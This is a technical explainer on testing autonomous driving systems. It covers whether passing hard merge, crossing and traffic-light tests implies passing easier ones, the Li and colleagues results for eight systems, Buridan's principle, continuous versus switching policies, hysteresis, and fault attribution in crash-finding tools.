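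Each test also covers a smaller range of cases near the limit, where the car has less room to spare. A pass with 30 centimetres to spare covers only the cases within 15 centimetres on either side, and a pass with nothing to spare covers only the case tested. An engineer who relies on margins therefore needs to space tests most closely around the limit. For a consistent car, one pass at the limit covers every easier case.

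All three assumptions also require that the same test give the same result each time. Li and colleagues describe end-to-end systems as less deterministic than modular ones. If a system fails a test in one run out of twenty, a single pass doesn't show that it can reliably pass that test, let alone easier ones. The engineer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Starting from the middle of a manoeuvre

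Li and colleagues' order compares two merge tests only when two of the four parameters, the starting position and speed of the car under test, are the same in both. Consistency therefore lets a pass imply passes at longer distances to the approaching car and the stopped traffic, but not from other starting positions or speeds.

A car that starts braking 50 metres before an obstacle later passes the points 40, 30 and 20 metres before it. If it stops safely, the engineer can count a test that begins at any of those points, at the speed the car had there, as passed too, but only if the car has the property that Li and colleagues call determinacy. This means that after a restart from the middle of a manoeuvre, the car continues as it did before.

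If a car always brakes at 5 m/s², passing a hard braking test implies passing the easier tests that start partway through the same stop. From 10 m/s, the car stops in 10 metres, and halfway along it is travelling at 7.1 m/s. If a new test starts at 7.1 m/s with 5 metres to go, the car stops at the same place.

If the brakes take half a second to respond, a car moving at 10 m/s travels 5 metres before it slows and another 10 while braking, so it stops in 15 metres. After the first 10 metres, it is moving at 7.1 m/s with 5 metres left. A new test that gives the car 5 metres to stop from 7.1 m/s starts with the brakes off, so the car travels 3.5 metres before it begins to slow and stops 3.5 metres too far.

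The two runs match in speed and distance but not in the state of the brakes. A test that also set the initial braking force would reproduce the original stop. But a car on the road may well be moving at 7.1 m/s with its brakes off when an obstacle appears, so the restarted test covers a real situation that the longer run doesn't.

Li and colleagues measured much larger differences in real driving software. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop, and Autoware 22.1 metres more, when a test began at 27.5 m/s (99 km/h) than when they had just slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. A car at that speed covers either distance in a little under a second. Of the eight systems, only LGSVL's braking was determinate, and no system's acceleration was.

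At a crossing with a yield sign, the Carla system passed a test but caused a collision when restarted from a point partway through the same run. It first started 11.05 metres from the crossing at 5 m/s, with another car approaching from 27.6 metres away. It accelerated, got across first and stopped behind the vehicle ahead. After travelling 2.7 metres in that run, it was moving at 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When a new test started with exactly those values, the system accelerated more gently and collided with the other car in the crossing.

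A system is deterministic if the same start always leads to the same outcome, which is different from being determinate. The car with the half-second delay is deterministic, because it does the same thing every time it runs a given test, but it isn't determinate. A determinate car may still choose between waiting and going, as long as it continues the chosen manoeuvre in the same way after a restart.

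Li and colleagues suggest building in determinacy by generating each manoeuvre one step at a time, using a rule that depends only on the current state of the car and its surroundings. If the car's brakes respond slowly, that state would have to include how hard the car is already braking.

A car that was both consistent and determinate would need very few tests. The engineer would start each test at the greatest distance from which the car begins the manoeuvre, with the other vehicles at the limit. Determinacy would cover the later points along each run, and consistency would cover easier traffic at each of those points. The engineer would need to vary only the starting speed, and if the car's braking and acceleration change steadily with speed, testing both ends of a speed interval covers the speeds between them. Without determinacy, the engineer also has to test starts from partway through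 the manoeuvre, including ones like the 6.3 m/s start from which the Carla system crashed.

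## Do real driving systems that pass hard tests also pass easier ones?

Real driving systems that pass hard tests do not reliably pass easier ones. In a July 2025 paper, Li and colleagues compared test results for eight driving systems and concluded that five of them fail some test cases after passing harder ones. The five are Apollo, which is modular, and all four end-to-end systems. More detailed results for the end-to-end systems, from January 2025, suggest that some of these failures are repeatable faults, while others could be due to chance.

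### How the tests ran

The four end-to-end systems (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) ran in the Carla simulator. Carla's built-in driving system is one of the four modular systems. MILE's network outputs acceleration and steering commands directly, while the other three produce a path that a simple controller follows. InterFuser also has a separate safety module that adjusts the car's speed to the vehicles around it, and LMDrive uses a large language model.

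The end-to-end systems drive very slowly. Li and colleagues measured top speeds of 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) for MILE and LMDrive, 5 m/s for InterFuser and 4 m/s for Transfuser. The tests therefore began with the car standing still or moving at 4 m/s. In most tests, the approaching car started between 0 and 40 metres away, and the stopped traffic was between 0 and 520 metres beyond the merge point or crossing. The researchers ran each test case five times because the Carla simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation.

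The approaching car ran the same software as the car under test, so any crash between the two involves a mistake by the system being tested. In many other studies, blame is less clear. According to Li and colleagues, a later manual analysis blamed the other vehicles for 151 of 192 crashes produced by a tool called AV-Fuzzer. But with the same software in both cars, a merge test can also fail because the approaching car follows badly after a good merge.

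### Failures at the switch from waiting to going

Most failures occurred where a system changed from waiting to going. The table gives their share of the tests in each situation.

| System | Merge | Lane change | Yield-sign crossing | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | never went | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5%* | 47.5% | never went* |
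| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | always unsafe |
| InterFuser | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE | 9.5% | never went | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| Transfuser | 6.8% | never went | 71.5% | never went |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | never went | always unsafe | always unsafe |

*\*From two of its four starting states, the Carla system never went.*

MILE's merges show the typical pattern. Starting from a standstill at the merge point, MILE waited when the approaching car was up to 7.5 metres away and merged safely when the car was at least 12.5 metres away. At 10 metres, with the stopped traffic 40 metres or more beyond the merge point, it drove into the approaching car in all 65 runs. The dangerous range is less than 5 metres wide, so random tests could easily miss it.

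The highest rate, Transfuser's 71.5% at the yield-sign crossing, depends partly on which distances were tested. For each starting speed, the researchers tried ten distances for the approaching car, and Transfuser failed every run at the seven shortest. It never waited properly at those distances, so there was no switch from waiting to going. The percentage would have been lower if the researchers had tested more long distances. Of about 1,070 failed runs, only 30 ended in a collision. In most of the others, both cars were in the crossing at the same time but didn't touch.

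Systems that "never went" had different problems too. MILE and LMDrive couldn't change lanes even on an empty road. Transfuser could, but only if the stopped car in its own lane was at least 45 metres ahead, and the test placed that car 1.9 metres ahead. It failed the hard case and could manage an easier one, which is what one would expect of a limited but consistent system. (The text of the July paper leaves LMDrive out of its list of systems that never changed lanes, but the paper's table and the January results include it.)

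The July table also counts Transfuser's waiting at traffic lights as a failure. This seems unfair. According to the January paper, Transfuser's top speed of 4 m/s is too low to clear the crossing in time, so waiting was the right decision.

### Failures on easier cases

A system can fail near its limit and still pass every easier test, so failures at the switch are compatible with consistency. The next table shows inconsistent failures, in which the system failed a test after passing a harder one.

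| System | Situation | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | Merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | Lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE | Traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | Merge | 4.9% |

Apollo was also the only system that waited needlessly in some merges after going first in harder ones.

Li and colleagues consider failures on easier cases more insidious than failures at the switch, because they can turn up anywhere. Even a rate of 2% is therefore worth taking seriously. An engineer who tests only around the limit would miss these failures. But the percentages don't show why a system failed, and the run-by-run results in the January paper show quite different reasons for different systems.

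#### Transfuser: one bad distance

Transfuser provides the clearest evidence. In one set of merge tests, it started from a standstill, with the approaching car 25 metres away. Each test in the table is easier than the one above it.

| Stopped traffic beyond the merge point | Result of five runs |
|---|---|
| 400 m | 5 safe merges |
| 440 m | 5 crashes |
| 480 m | 5 safe merges |

The same thing happened when the approaching car was at other distances. Of Transfuser's 64 failures on easier merge cases, 61 occurred with the stopped traffic at 440 metres, too many for chance to plausibly explain.

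The cars merged successfully but crashed afterwards, when whichever car was behind failed to follow the one in front safely. The paper doesn't explain why 440 metres was special. Something about the simulated road at that point, such as its shape or background, may have caused the network's error. Moving the stopped traffic changes the amount of room available, but it also changes where the cars have to stop and what their cameras see there, which the definition of "harder" doesn't account for.

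InterFuser had a similar problem. When it approached the merge at 4 m/s and the other car was 4.2 metres from the merge point, it should have waited no matter how far away the stopped traffic was. It waited in all five runs with that traffic at 80 or 280 metres, but at 200 metres it drove into the other car every time.

#### LMDrive: more road, more mistakes

Many of LMDrive's failures had nothing to do with other traffic. After merging, it sometimes drove off the road on the way to the stopped vehicle, mostly when that vehicle was far away. In the tests that began at 4 m/s, at least one of the two cars left the road in 4 of the 88 cases where the stopped vehicle was 40 to 320 metres away, and in 27 of the 55 cases where it was at least 360 metres away.

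The longer drive is probably part of the reason. At LMDrive's top speed, 40 metres takes about 6 seconds and 520 metres takes about 80. If a system has a small chance of leaving the road every second, it will fail more often in a longer test, even if that test gives it more room. The increase looks too sharp to be explained by length alone, so some stretches of the road may also have been harder for LMDrive than others.

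A car could avoid the extra risk by repeating its manoeuvre from the harder case and stopping soon after the merge, but no one would want that on a clear road. Anyone who relies on consistency should therefore check whether the easier case is also longer, and separately test lane-keeping over long distances.

#### MILE: possibly chance

MILE has the highest rate in the table, but its results are the weakest evidence of inconsistency. When MILE started the traffic light test from a standstill, it sometimes left the crossing too late.

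A stopped car 200 metres beyond the crossing should not affect this, and neither should one at 520 metres. With the stopped car at 200 metres, MILE passed all five runs. At 520 metres it failed two of five, which looks like a failure on an easier case. But across the 13 distances from 40 to 520 metres, MILE failed 20 of 65 runs, or 31%. Suppose the true failure rate was 31% at every distance. The chance of passing five runs in a row is then

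0.69⁵ ≈ 16%

About two of the 13 distances should show five passes by luck, and two did, at 200 and 280 metres. The results therefore fit a system that is equally unreliable at every distance, and the passes in the "harder" cases may mean very little.

Some of InterFuser's crashes also look random. It crashed in 4 of the 390 runs in which it merged from a standstill with the approaching car at least 15 metres away and the stopped traffic at least 40 metres away. Each crash occurred in a different test case, and InterFuser passed that case in the other four runs. A 1% crash rate in every test case would produce much the same pattern.

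A car that crashes at random in 1% of easy merges is not fit for the road. To find such a fault, the tester needs to repeat the same case many more times, whereas finding a fault that occurs at a particular distance requires trying more distances. Five runs have only a 5% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 1% of runs, and it takes about 300 to raise that chance to 95%.

### Different results from the same test

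InterFuser's results varied most near the point where it switched from waiting to going. In one merge test, with the approaching car at 11.3 metres and the stopped traffic at 400 metres, it merged safely twice, waited once and crashed twice. InterFuser hit the approaching car in one crash and was hit by it in the other.

Li and colleagues can't fully tell how much of this variation comes from the software and how much from the simulator. A system that always reacts the same way to the same camera image may still change its decision if the simulator supplies a slightly different image. A tester who ran each case once could then record a pass in a hard case and a failure in an easier one, and wrongly blame the driving policy.

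This doesn't fully excuse the system, because real cameras never produce exactly the same image twice either, and a good driving system has to cope with small differences. MILE coped with them in the merge tests, where all five runs of every case gave the same result, but its results at the traffic lights varied in the same simulator. Small differences in the input seem to matter most when a system is close to a limit, either the point where it would switch from one action to another or a deadline it can only just meet.

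Li and colleagues also changed details that should not matter. In tests of the modular systems, they rotated the whole scene on the map without changing the vehicles' speeds or the distances between them. The rotated test is exactly as hard as the original, but systems could pass one and fail the other.

In another test, LMDrive was stopped at the entrance to a merge with a car approaching from 35 metres away, and it merged ahead of that car. When the researchers added a second car 45 metres from the merge point, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second car should not have changed the decision, because a vehicle that can merge safely ahead of the first car can also merge safely ahead of the one behind it.

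LMDrive's change in behaviour is unlikely to be random variation. In the January tests from a standstill, with a single car approaching from 35 metres and the stopped traffic at least 40 metres away, it didn't wait in any of 65 runs. But 35 metres is only slightly more than the distance at which it began to hesitate, so a small influence from the second car may have been enough to make it wait. Waiting was also safe, and a nervous human driver might have done the same. The result matters mainly because Li and colleagues' method represents a busy road by its nearest vehicles, and a test with one approaching car doesn't show what LMDrive would do in front of a line of them.

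### Passing a hard test for the wrong reason

InterFuser passed 140 of its 150 runs in the yellow-light test, which requires a car to judge whether it can get across in time. The researchers then gave it a much simpler test, in which the light was already red, and it drove through. MILE also ran the red light. Both systems may have done well at the yellow light simply because they kept going.

Strictly, this isn't a failure of consistency, because a car can safely go or stop at the yellow light but can only safely stop at a red one. By the definition of "harder", the red-light test is not the easier one, even though any learner driver would find it easier. An engineer therefore can't use the ranking of test cases to decide which basic skills to leave untested.

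The red-light result also depends on the situation. On longer drives in the same simulator, InterFuser often stopped for red lights well before the crossing, and sometimes had to wait through several light changes. It ran between 0.11 and 0.69 red lights per kilometre, depending on the set of routes. MILE ran as many as 1.71 per kilometre.

These longer drives come from the Carla Leaderboard benchmark, which Li and colleagues ran on the four end-to-end systems to compare it with their own tests. InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no crashes at merges on the benchmark, but all three crashed in the short merge tests. The benchmark was better at finding mistakes in routine driving.

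The two methods gave consistent results for Transfuser. On one set of 36 routes, averaging 1.6 kilometres each, it caused 15 crashes while following another vehicle. The other three systems each caused between one and three. This supports the idea that its strange crashes 440 metres beyond the merge point were part of a wider problem with following other cars. Even so, Transfuser got the second-highest score on those routes.

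MILE's results show that one kind of test can reveal little about another. Its merges were the most predictable of the four, but on the same routes it crashed in 55 of 116 tests in which a pedestrian stepped into the road. Li and colleagues say that such crashes are hard to avoid completely, because the simulated pedestrian keeps walking and can run into the side of the car. But InterFuser crashed in only four of these tests and Transfuser in two, so a better system could probably have avoided most of MILE's crashes.

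### Consistent systems can still be bad drivers

Autoware, Carla and LGSVL never failed an easier case after passing a harder one, but this consistency doesn't make them the best drivers. LGSVL failed 31.5% of its merge tests at the switch and every traffic light test. Autoware never changed lanes, and a system that always waits has little chance to be inconsistent about when to go. Apollo was inconsistent but had by far the lowest rate of failures at the switch in merges.

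But if LGSVL really is consistent, an engineer can find where its unsafe range ends and trust it in easier cases. The engineer has to keep testing Apollo in easier cases, even though it drives better than LGSVL in many of them.

None of the eight systems is determinate, so an engineer would have to test many starting positions and speeds separately, even for the three that appear consistent.

### How far the results apply

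All eight systems are openly available, and Li and colleagues tested them only in simulation. The four end-to-end systems date from 2022 to 2024. None of the eight runs a commercial robotaxi, so their failure rates are not direct evidence about cars such as Waymo's. The end-to-end systems also drove slowly, which Li and colleagues warn may hide faults that appear only at higher speeds.

The percentages also depend on which cases the researchers chose, so a 4% failure rate in a grid of test cases does not imply the same rate on the road.

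But one repeatable exception is enough to show that a system is inconsistent, and Transfuser's crashes at 440 metres are one. A manufacturer that wants to infer safety in easy traffic from passing tests at the limit would need evidence that its own system is consistent. It could start by running a sample of the easier cases many times each, including long drives after the manoeuvre and scenes with extra vehicles that should make no difference.

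## Why can a car that is safe at both extremes crash in between?

A car that waits for a nearby vehicle and goes ahead of a distant one must switch from waiting to going at some distance in between. Li and colleagues measured many failures at this switch, although some may come from miscalculation. A car that calculates correctly at both extremes can also crash there by doing something halfway between waiting and going.

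Suppose the car under test starts 20 metres from a merge point at 5 m/s while another car approaches at 15 m/s. The two cars must never both be within 5 metres of that point. The test car's policy brakes at 1 m/s² when the other car starts 50 metres away and accelerates at 2 m/s² when the other car starts 60 metres away. Between those distances, the acceleration rises smoothly by 0.3 m/s² per metre.

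| Approaching car starts at | Acceleration | Car under test is near the merge point | Approaching car is near it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | −1.0 m/s² | only after the other has passed | 3.0–3.7 s | pass |
| 52 m | −0.4 m/s² | 3.5–6.9 s | 3.1–3.8 s | **fail** |
| 55 m | 0.5 m/s² | 2.6–4.1 s | 3.3–4.0 s | **fail** |
| 57 m | 1.1 m/s² | 2.4–3.6 s | 3.5–4.1 s | **fail** |
| 60 m | 2.0 m/s² | 2.1–3.1 s | 3.7–4.3 s | pass |

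At 55 metres, either waiting or accelerating fully would have been safe. The compromise fails, as does any other steady acceleration between about −0.6 and 1.5 m/s². A designer can narrow the range of distances at which the car fails by making the acceleration change more steeply with distance. But as long as the acceleration changes without a jump, it has to pass through the dangerous values at some distance.

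This car is also inconsistent, since it passes at 50 metres but fails the easier case at 55. Any car that waits in hard cases, goes in easy ones and changes smoothly from one to the other is inconsistent in the same way.

### A driver at a level crossing

The general argument comes from *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport 1984, revised 2012). According to the principle, no system is guaranteed to choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a quantity that varies continuously. The name refers to the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan and the story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay.

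Lamport's main example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and then either crosses or waits for the train. Let the train arrive at time 0, let x be the time the car reaches the stop sign, and let A(x) be the car's position when the train arrives. If the car reaches the sign long before the train arrives, A(x) is on the far side of the track. If it reaches the sign after the train arrives, A(x) is on the near side. If A(x) is continuous, it takes every value in between, so for some x the car is in the middle of the track when the train arrives. Because the track has width, the car is on it for a range of x.

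A sensible driver could end up there by starting to cross, hesitating, and switching between the brake and the accelerator. Lamport notes that people hesitate like this when either choice would be acceptable, because there is time to cross but not so much that waiting would be silly.

A rule to wait whenever the choice is unclear can help by leaving more time, but Lamport argues that deciding whether the choice is unclear is another decision of the same kind. In the merge with the other car at 60 metres, a car that holds its speed can still start accelerating and go first during the first 1.1 seconds. For another 1.4 seconds, it can still brake and wait. After that, neither works. A rule to wait if the car has not acted after one second makes a crash much less likely, but the car could in principle still be undecided when the last chance to brake has passed.

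The argument depends on continuity, which still applies when a computer makes the decision, because the computer's circuits are physical objects. A line of code that compares a distance with 51.4 metres is meant to return only "go" or "wait". But if 0 volts stands for one answer and 5 volts for the other, a circuit that reads a signal while it is changing can get stuck at 2.5 volts, which some parts of the computer treat as a 0 and others as a 1. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Engineers solved the problem by giving the circuit a little more time, because the probability that it is still stuck falls exponentially with time.

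So the principle matters little in practice for a car whose program compares a number with a threshold. It matters much more for a network that turns sensor data directly into smoothly varying steering and acceleration, because the compromise is an ordinary output for such a network, and the car may carry it out for several seconds.

### A tree in the road

Lamport's other driver is heading for a tree in the middle of the road and has to pass it on the left or the right. If the car keeps its speed, it will hit the tree from some starting positions. The driver can avoid this by slowing down more the closer the car's path comes to the tree, and stopping if the path leads into it. This response is continuous and never causes a collision. The driver might sit in front of the tree for a long time without choosing a side, but Lamport considers that much less likely than a crash would be if the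 driver never stopped.

Stopping works here because the position in front of the tree, between the two routes, is safe. At the railway, every position between the waiting point and the far side is on the track. A merge is like the railway because a car that stops before the merge point has only waited, and it must still pass through the conflict area to reach the main road.

Being able to move in more directions does not make up for being unable to stop. Two aircraft on a collision course can climb and dive as well as turn, but Lamport shows that if both have to keep flying towards their destinations, they will still collide from some starting positions.

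### Smooth policies and obstacles

In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for driving policies. They studied networks that learn by trial and error, which usually produce a continuous policy, meaning that a small change in the car's position causes only a small change in steering.

Suppose cars start from every point on a loop around an obstacle, all with the same continuous policy. As they drive, the loop they form moves and stretches but never breaks. If they all reach a goal area away from the obstacle within a set time, the loop ends up beside the obstacle instead of around it. Like a rubber band lying on the ground around a tall post, the loop can't get there without passing through the obstacle, so at least one car must have hit it.

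The theorem applies only when the starting positions surround the obstacle, the goal area has no obstacle inside it, the vehicle itself responds continuously, and there is a time limit. The time limit rules out Lamport's driver who stops in front of the tree.

On most roads, traffic comes from one direction and the starting positions don't surround an obstacle. A continuous policy can then be safe by always passing on the same side. But it would do so even when the other way round is much shorter, and Lamport points out that nobody would pass to the right of a tree at the right-hand edge of the road. If the policy instead passes on the left when the car starts on the left of the lane, and on the right when it starts on the right, Zou and colleagues show that it must fail from some starting position in between.

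Control engineers already knew of a closely related limit. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, call it well known that continuous control can't bring a vehicle safely around an obstacle from every starting point. Zou and colleagues' more useful contribution is showing the failure in learned policies.

Researchers trained a simulated car to drive along a line, go round a stationary obstacle and return to the line. In tests from random starting positions, the better of two continuous policies scored about as well as a policy that could jump between left and right, and appeared just as safe. The researchers then started the car 1 centimetre left of the centre line, exactly on it, and 1 centimetre right of it. The jumping policy steered firmly round one side or the other, but the continuous policy changed its steering gradually from one start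 to the next and broke the safety limit.

In another simulated task, closer to a merge, a vehicle approached from the left at constant speed, and the car could speed up to pass ahead of it or slow down to let it through. The continuous policies again blended the two actions near the changeover, while the jumping policy switched abruptly.

Zou and colleagues also drove a real wheeled robot at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle in the middle of its path. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side and hit it when it started in the centre. With the jumping policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position. The robot was slow and the layout was symmetrical, which makes the failure easy to produce. A less symmetrical scene would still have a dangerous starting position, but it would be away from the centre.

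The jumping policy comes from a network that outputs two possible manoeuvres and a probability for each. The robot carries out the more probable one. Each manoeuvre changes smoothly with position, but the action jumps from one to the other where their probabilities cross.

### A very small target

In the simulation, the starting positions that led to a failure covered less than a centimetre. If a car's starting position varies evenly across 2 metres of lane and one centimetre of that is dangerous, the car fails one time in 200. A tester who picks positions at random needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Zou and colleagues think this is why earlier researchers missed the problem.

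Vibrations and sensor errors in a real car prevent a tester from deliberately reproducing a failure that occurs in such a narrow range, but they don't make the failure any rarer on the road. Lamport compares this to balancing a ball on a knife edge. Random vibrations make it practically impossible to balance the ball on purpose, but if the ball lands at random, they are as likely to keep it on the edge as to push it off.

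No one knows how often this causes real accidents. Lamport says only that the probability is very small, which could mean once in an eon or once a year. When investigators can't explain a collision at a railway crossing, they usually assume that the driver misjudged the train's speed or didn't see the train, and they have not looked for indecision.

### Rules that overlap

A policy made of separate manoeuvres avoids the compromise, but its designer must ensure that at least one manoeuvre is always available. Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues worked through this problem in *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (2018), for a car approaching a light that has just turned yellow. The car chooses a constant acceleration and must be outside the crossing when the light turns red.

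No continuous rule can keep a car safe for every starting position and speed. A safe car ends up either short of the crossing or past it, with no safe outcome in between. The possible starting positions and speeds form one unbroken range, so a continuous rule that was always safe would have to leave the car on the same side from every start. That is impossible, because a car that starts far away can't get through in time and a car that has already crossed can't go back.

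One solution uses two rules. The car may go if the acceleration it needs is within its limits, and may stop if the braking it needs is within its limits. In many cases both rules apply, and the program may pick either. It can make different choices in identical situations, and both will be safe.

This works only if the two rules together cover every case. If the light stays yellow for 3 seconds and the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², Sherman and colleagues' conditions hold for a crossing 8 metres wide at speeds below 30 m/s, with half a metre to spare on each side. They don't hold for a crossing 20 metres wide, because a car that has just rolled into it when the light turns yellow can't get out in time.

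### Changing back and forth

A policy that jumps may also keep jumping. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues proved in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that very small measurement errors can hold such a system at the dividing line. Suppose a car passes an obstacle on whichever side it is nearer to. It is just left of centre, but a sensor error places it on the right, so it steers right. It crosses the centre, the next error places it on the left, and it steers left again. The car chooses a side every time, but the repeated switching keeps it near the centre until it hits the obstacle.

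To remedy this, Sanfelice and colleagues use hysteresis, which means keeping the current choice until the case for changing it is strong. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the heating doesn't switch on and off repeatedly around 20.

In one example, a robot arm starts midway between two targets and must move to one of them. The cost of moving to a target grows with the square of its distance. The arm may switch targets once its current target costs 1.3 times as much as the other, and must switch once it costs twice as much. If the targets are 1 metre either side of the middle, an arm heading right may switch to the left target only when it is about 7 centimetres left of the middle, and must switch at about 17, so errors of a few centimetres no longer affect its choice.

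For the merge, suppose the car estimates how far away the approaching car started, with an error of up to 1 metre. It could decide to go if the estimate is at least 56 metres and reverse that decision only if a later estimate falls below 53. Errors alone can move the estimate by at most 2 metres, so they can't reverse the decision. As long as the estimate stays at or above 53 metres, the approaching car started at least 52 metres away, and going is safe from 51.4. The designer shouldn't make the band between the two thresholds too wide, because the car must still be able to reverse its decision if the approaching car speeds up.

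Resistance to change can also leave a vehicle stuck. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot with two almost equally good first steps and a small penalty for changing speed. Each time the robot replans, standing still for one more moment scores slightly better than either step, so it never moves.

### Changing classifications in Tempe

A system can also switch back and forth in how it classifies an object, before it plans any manoeuvre. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated her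 as standing still or travelling along the next lane, rather than as likely to cross in front of the car.

About 3.9 seconds before the crash, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 45 mph. Even within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for another second because Uber had added a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking down at a phone.

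Like the flickering car, this car made each new decision without regard to what had gone before. The crash is not an example of Lamport's principle, though, because the car was not caught between two safe manoeuvres. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

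Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. Unlike hysteresis, this doesn't stop the label from switching back and forth, but the system no longer loses track of the object's movement. When Uber ran the revised software on the sensor data from the crash, the software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The revision included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the positions helped.

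### Halving the gap

Engineers can use the same kind of binary search that locates a pass-fail boundary to look for failures near the point where the car switches between going and waiting. They repeatedly halve the gap between a case in which the car goes and one in which it waits, so they can start from two passes instead of a pass and a failure.

If the two cases are 10 metres apart, the gap after n halvings is

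10/2ⁿ metres

Ten halvings reduce it to just under 1 centimetre.

Suppose the car fails only when the approaching car starts between 53.20 and 53.21 metres away. The engineer begins with two results, that the car waits at 50 metres and goes at 60, and halves the interval between waiting and going with each run. The car goes at 55 metres, waits at 52.5, goes at 53.75, waits at 53.125, and goes at 53.44 and 53.28. It fails on the seventh run, at 53.203 metres.

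Ten runs are always enough to find a single failing range one centimetre wide. The cases at both ends of the gap pass, so the whole failing range stays between them. After nine halvings, the gap is 1.95 centimetres wide and the failing range fills more than half of it, so the tenth run, at the midpoint, must fall inside the failing range. Random tests over the same 10 metres would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

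Hardware engineers have used a similar approach. Lamport mentions that a device that normally decides within a microsecond can hang for milliseconds when tested with a circuit designed to find its point of indecision. The time a car takes to decide could be just as informative. If it starts to accelerate after 0.2 seconds at 55 metres but after 0.9 seconds at 53.3 metres, the engineer has a warning before anything goes wrong.

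If the policy jumps from waiting to going, the search may end with two safe runs less than a centimetre apart, one in which the car goes and one in which it waits. The engineer can then repeat both many times with realistic sensor errors to see whether the car switches back and forth between going and waiting. Repetition also helps if the car behaves differently from run to run, since a single odd result could send the search into the wrong half of the range.

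A binary search finds only one switch even if there are several, and the engineer has to repeat it for each starting speed.

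## What do extreme cases contain that intermediate cases do not?

Suppose a car that passes a hard case also passes every easier one. An engineer can then infer from a pass at the extreme that the car will pass in the middle of the range, and from a failure in the middle that it will fail at the extreme. Neither a failure at the extreme nor a pass in the middle shows how the car will do in the other kind of case.

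| Result | What follows for a consistent car |
|---|---|
| Pass at the extreme | it passes in the middle too |
| Fail at the extreme | nothing about the middle |
| Pass in the middle | nothing about the extreme |
| Fail in the middle | it fails at the extreme too |

The last row follows from the first. Suppose a consistent car fails a merge when the approaching car starts 60 metres away. It must also fail at 52 metres, because a consistent car that passes at 52 would also pass at 60.

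A failure at the extreme is a good reason to test easier cases, but it doesn't predict how those tests will turn out. If two consistent cars both fail at 52 metres, one might pass from 53 metres upwards and the other only from 100.

Many extreme tests also differ from ordinary driving in more than distance. The other driver may be speeding, the road may be wet, or an emergency system may take over the driving. Such a factor can cause a failure that would never happen in an ordinary merge, or a pass that has little to do with how the car normally drives. After such a pass, even the first row of the table is no help.

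### Other drivers who break the rules

Programs that search for crashes often find ones that another driver caused. For *DiaVio*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran two of these programs for 24 hours each. AV-Fuzzer, which varies the speeds and manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles, produced 192 crashes involving a car driven by the Apollo driving system. DriveFuzz produced 19 with a different driving system. Two of the researchers then spent three days working out who was to blame for each crash.

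*Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, by Huai, Chen and colleagues, compares its method with a simpler one that surrounds a car driven by Apollo with vehicles that hold a constant speed and ignore traffic rules and everyone else on the road. Although nobody had designed these simpler tests to be difficult, they produced 1,109 crashes in 240 hours, none of them Apollo's fault. In 1,097 of the crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of Apollo's car, which was cruising normally or standing still.

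| Tests | Crashes | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that ignore everyone (Huai and colleagues) | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer (Lu and colleagues) | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz (Lu and colleagues) | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| Carla Leaderboard (Li and colleagues) | 104 | 25 (24%) |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. In 13 of the AV-Fuzzer crashes, another vehicle overtook and had almost finished moving into the lane when the self-driving car hit it from behind. The researchers blamed the overtaking driver for cutting in too closely. Their language model, trained on real accident reports, classified the self-driving car as at fault for not braking in time. If that classification is correct, the other drivers' share falls from 79% to 72%.

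The share of violations that are the self-driving car's fault depends heavily on how testers program the other vehicles. In a follow-up study, *DynNPC*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) let the other vehicles react to the self-driving car and the traffic lights during each run, and normally kept them from changing lanes within 30 metres of the car. On a straight road, Apollo was to blame for 81% of the violations, compared with 15% when AV-Fuzzer controlled the traffic. The violations include traffic offences and failures to reach the destination as well as crashes. The best earlier testing program reached 74% on the straight road, but only 56% at a crossroads, where DynNPC reached 82%.

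A crash can be someone else's fault and still be avoidable. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues programmed one or two vehicles to steer towards a self-driving car for three to five seconds, then searched for paths that would have kept the car safe. They estimate that an ideal system could have avoided more than 90% of the crashes by acting about two seconds earlier. In one case, two of these vehicles came up from behind, and the car could have escaped by changing lanes immediately.

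That estimate is probably generous, because the search kept the attackers on their original paths and didn't allow for one that follows the car into the next lane. But the search does show that most of these tests were fair.

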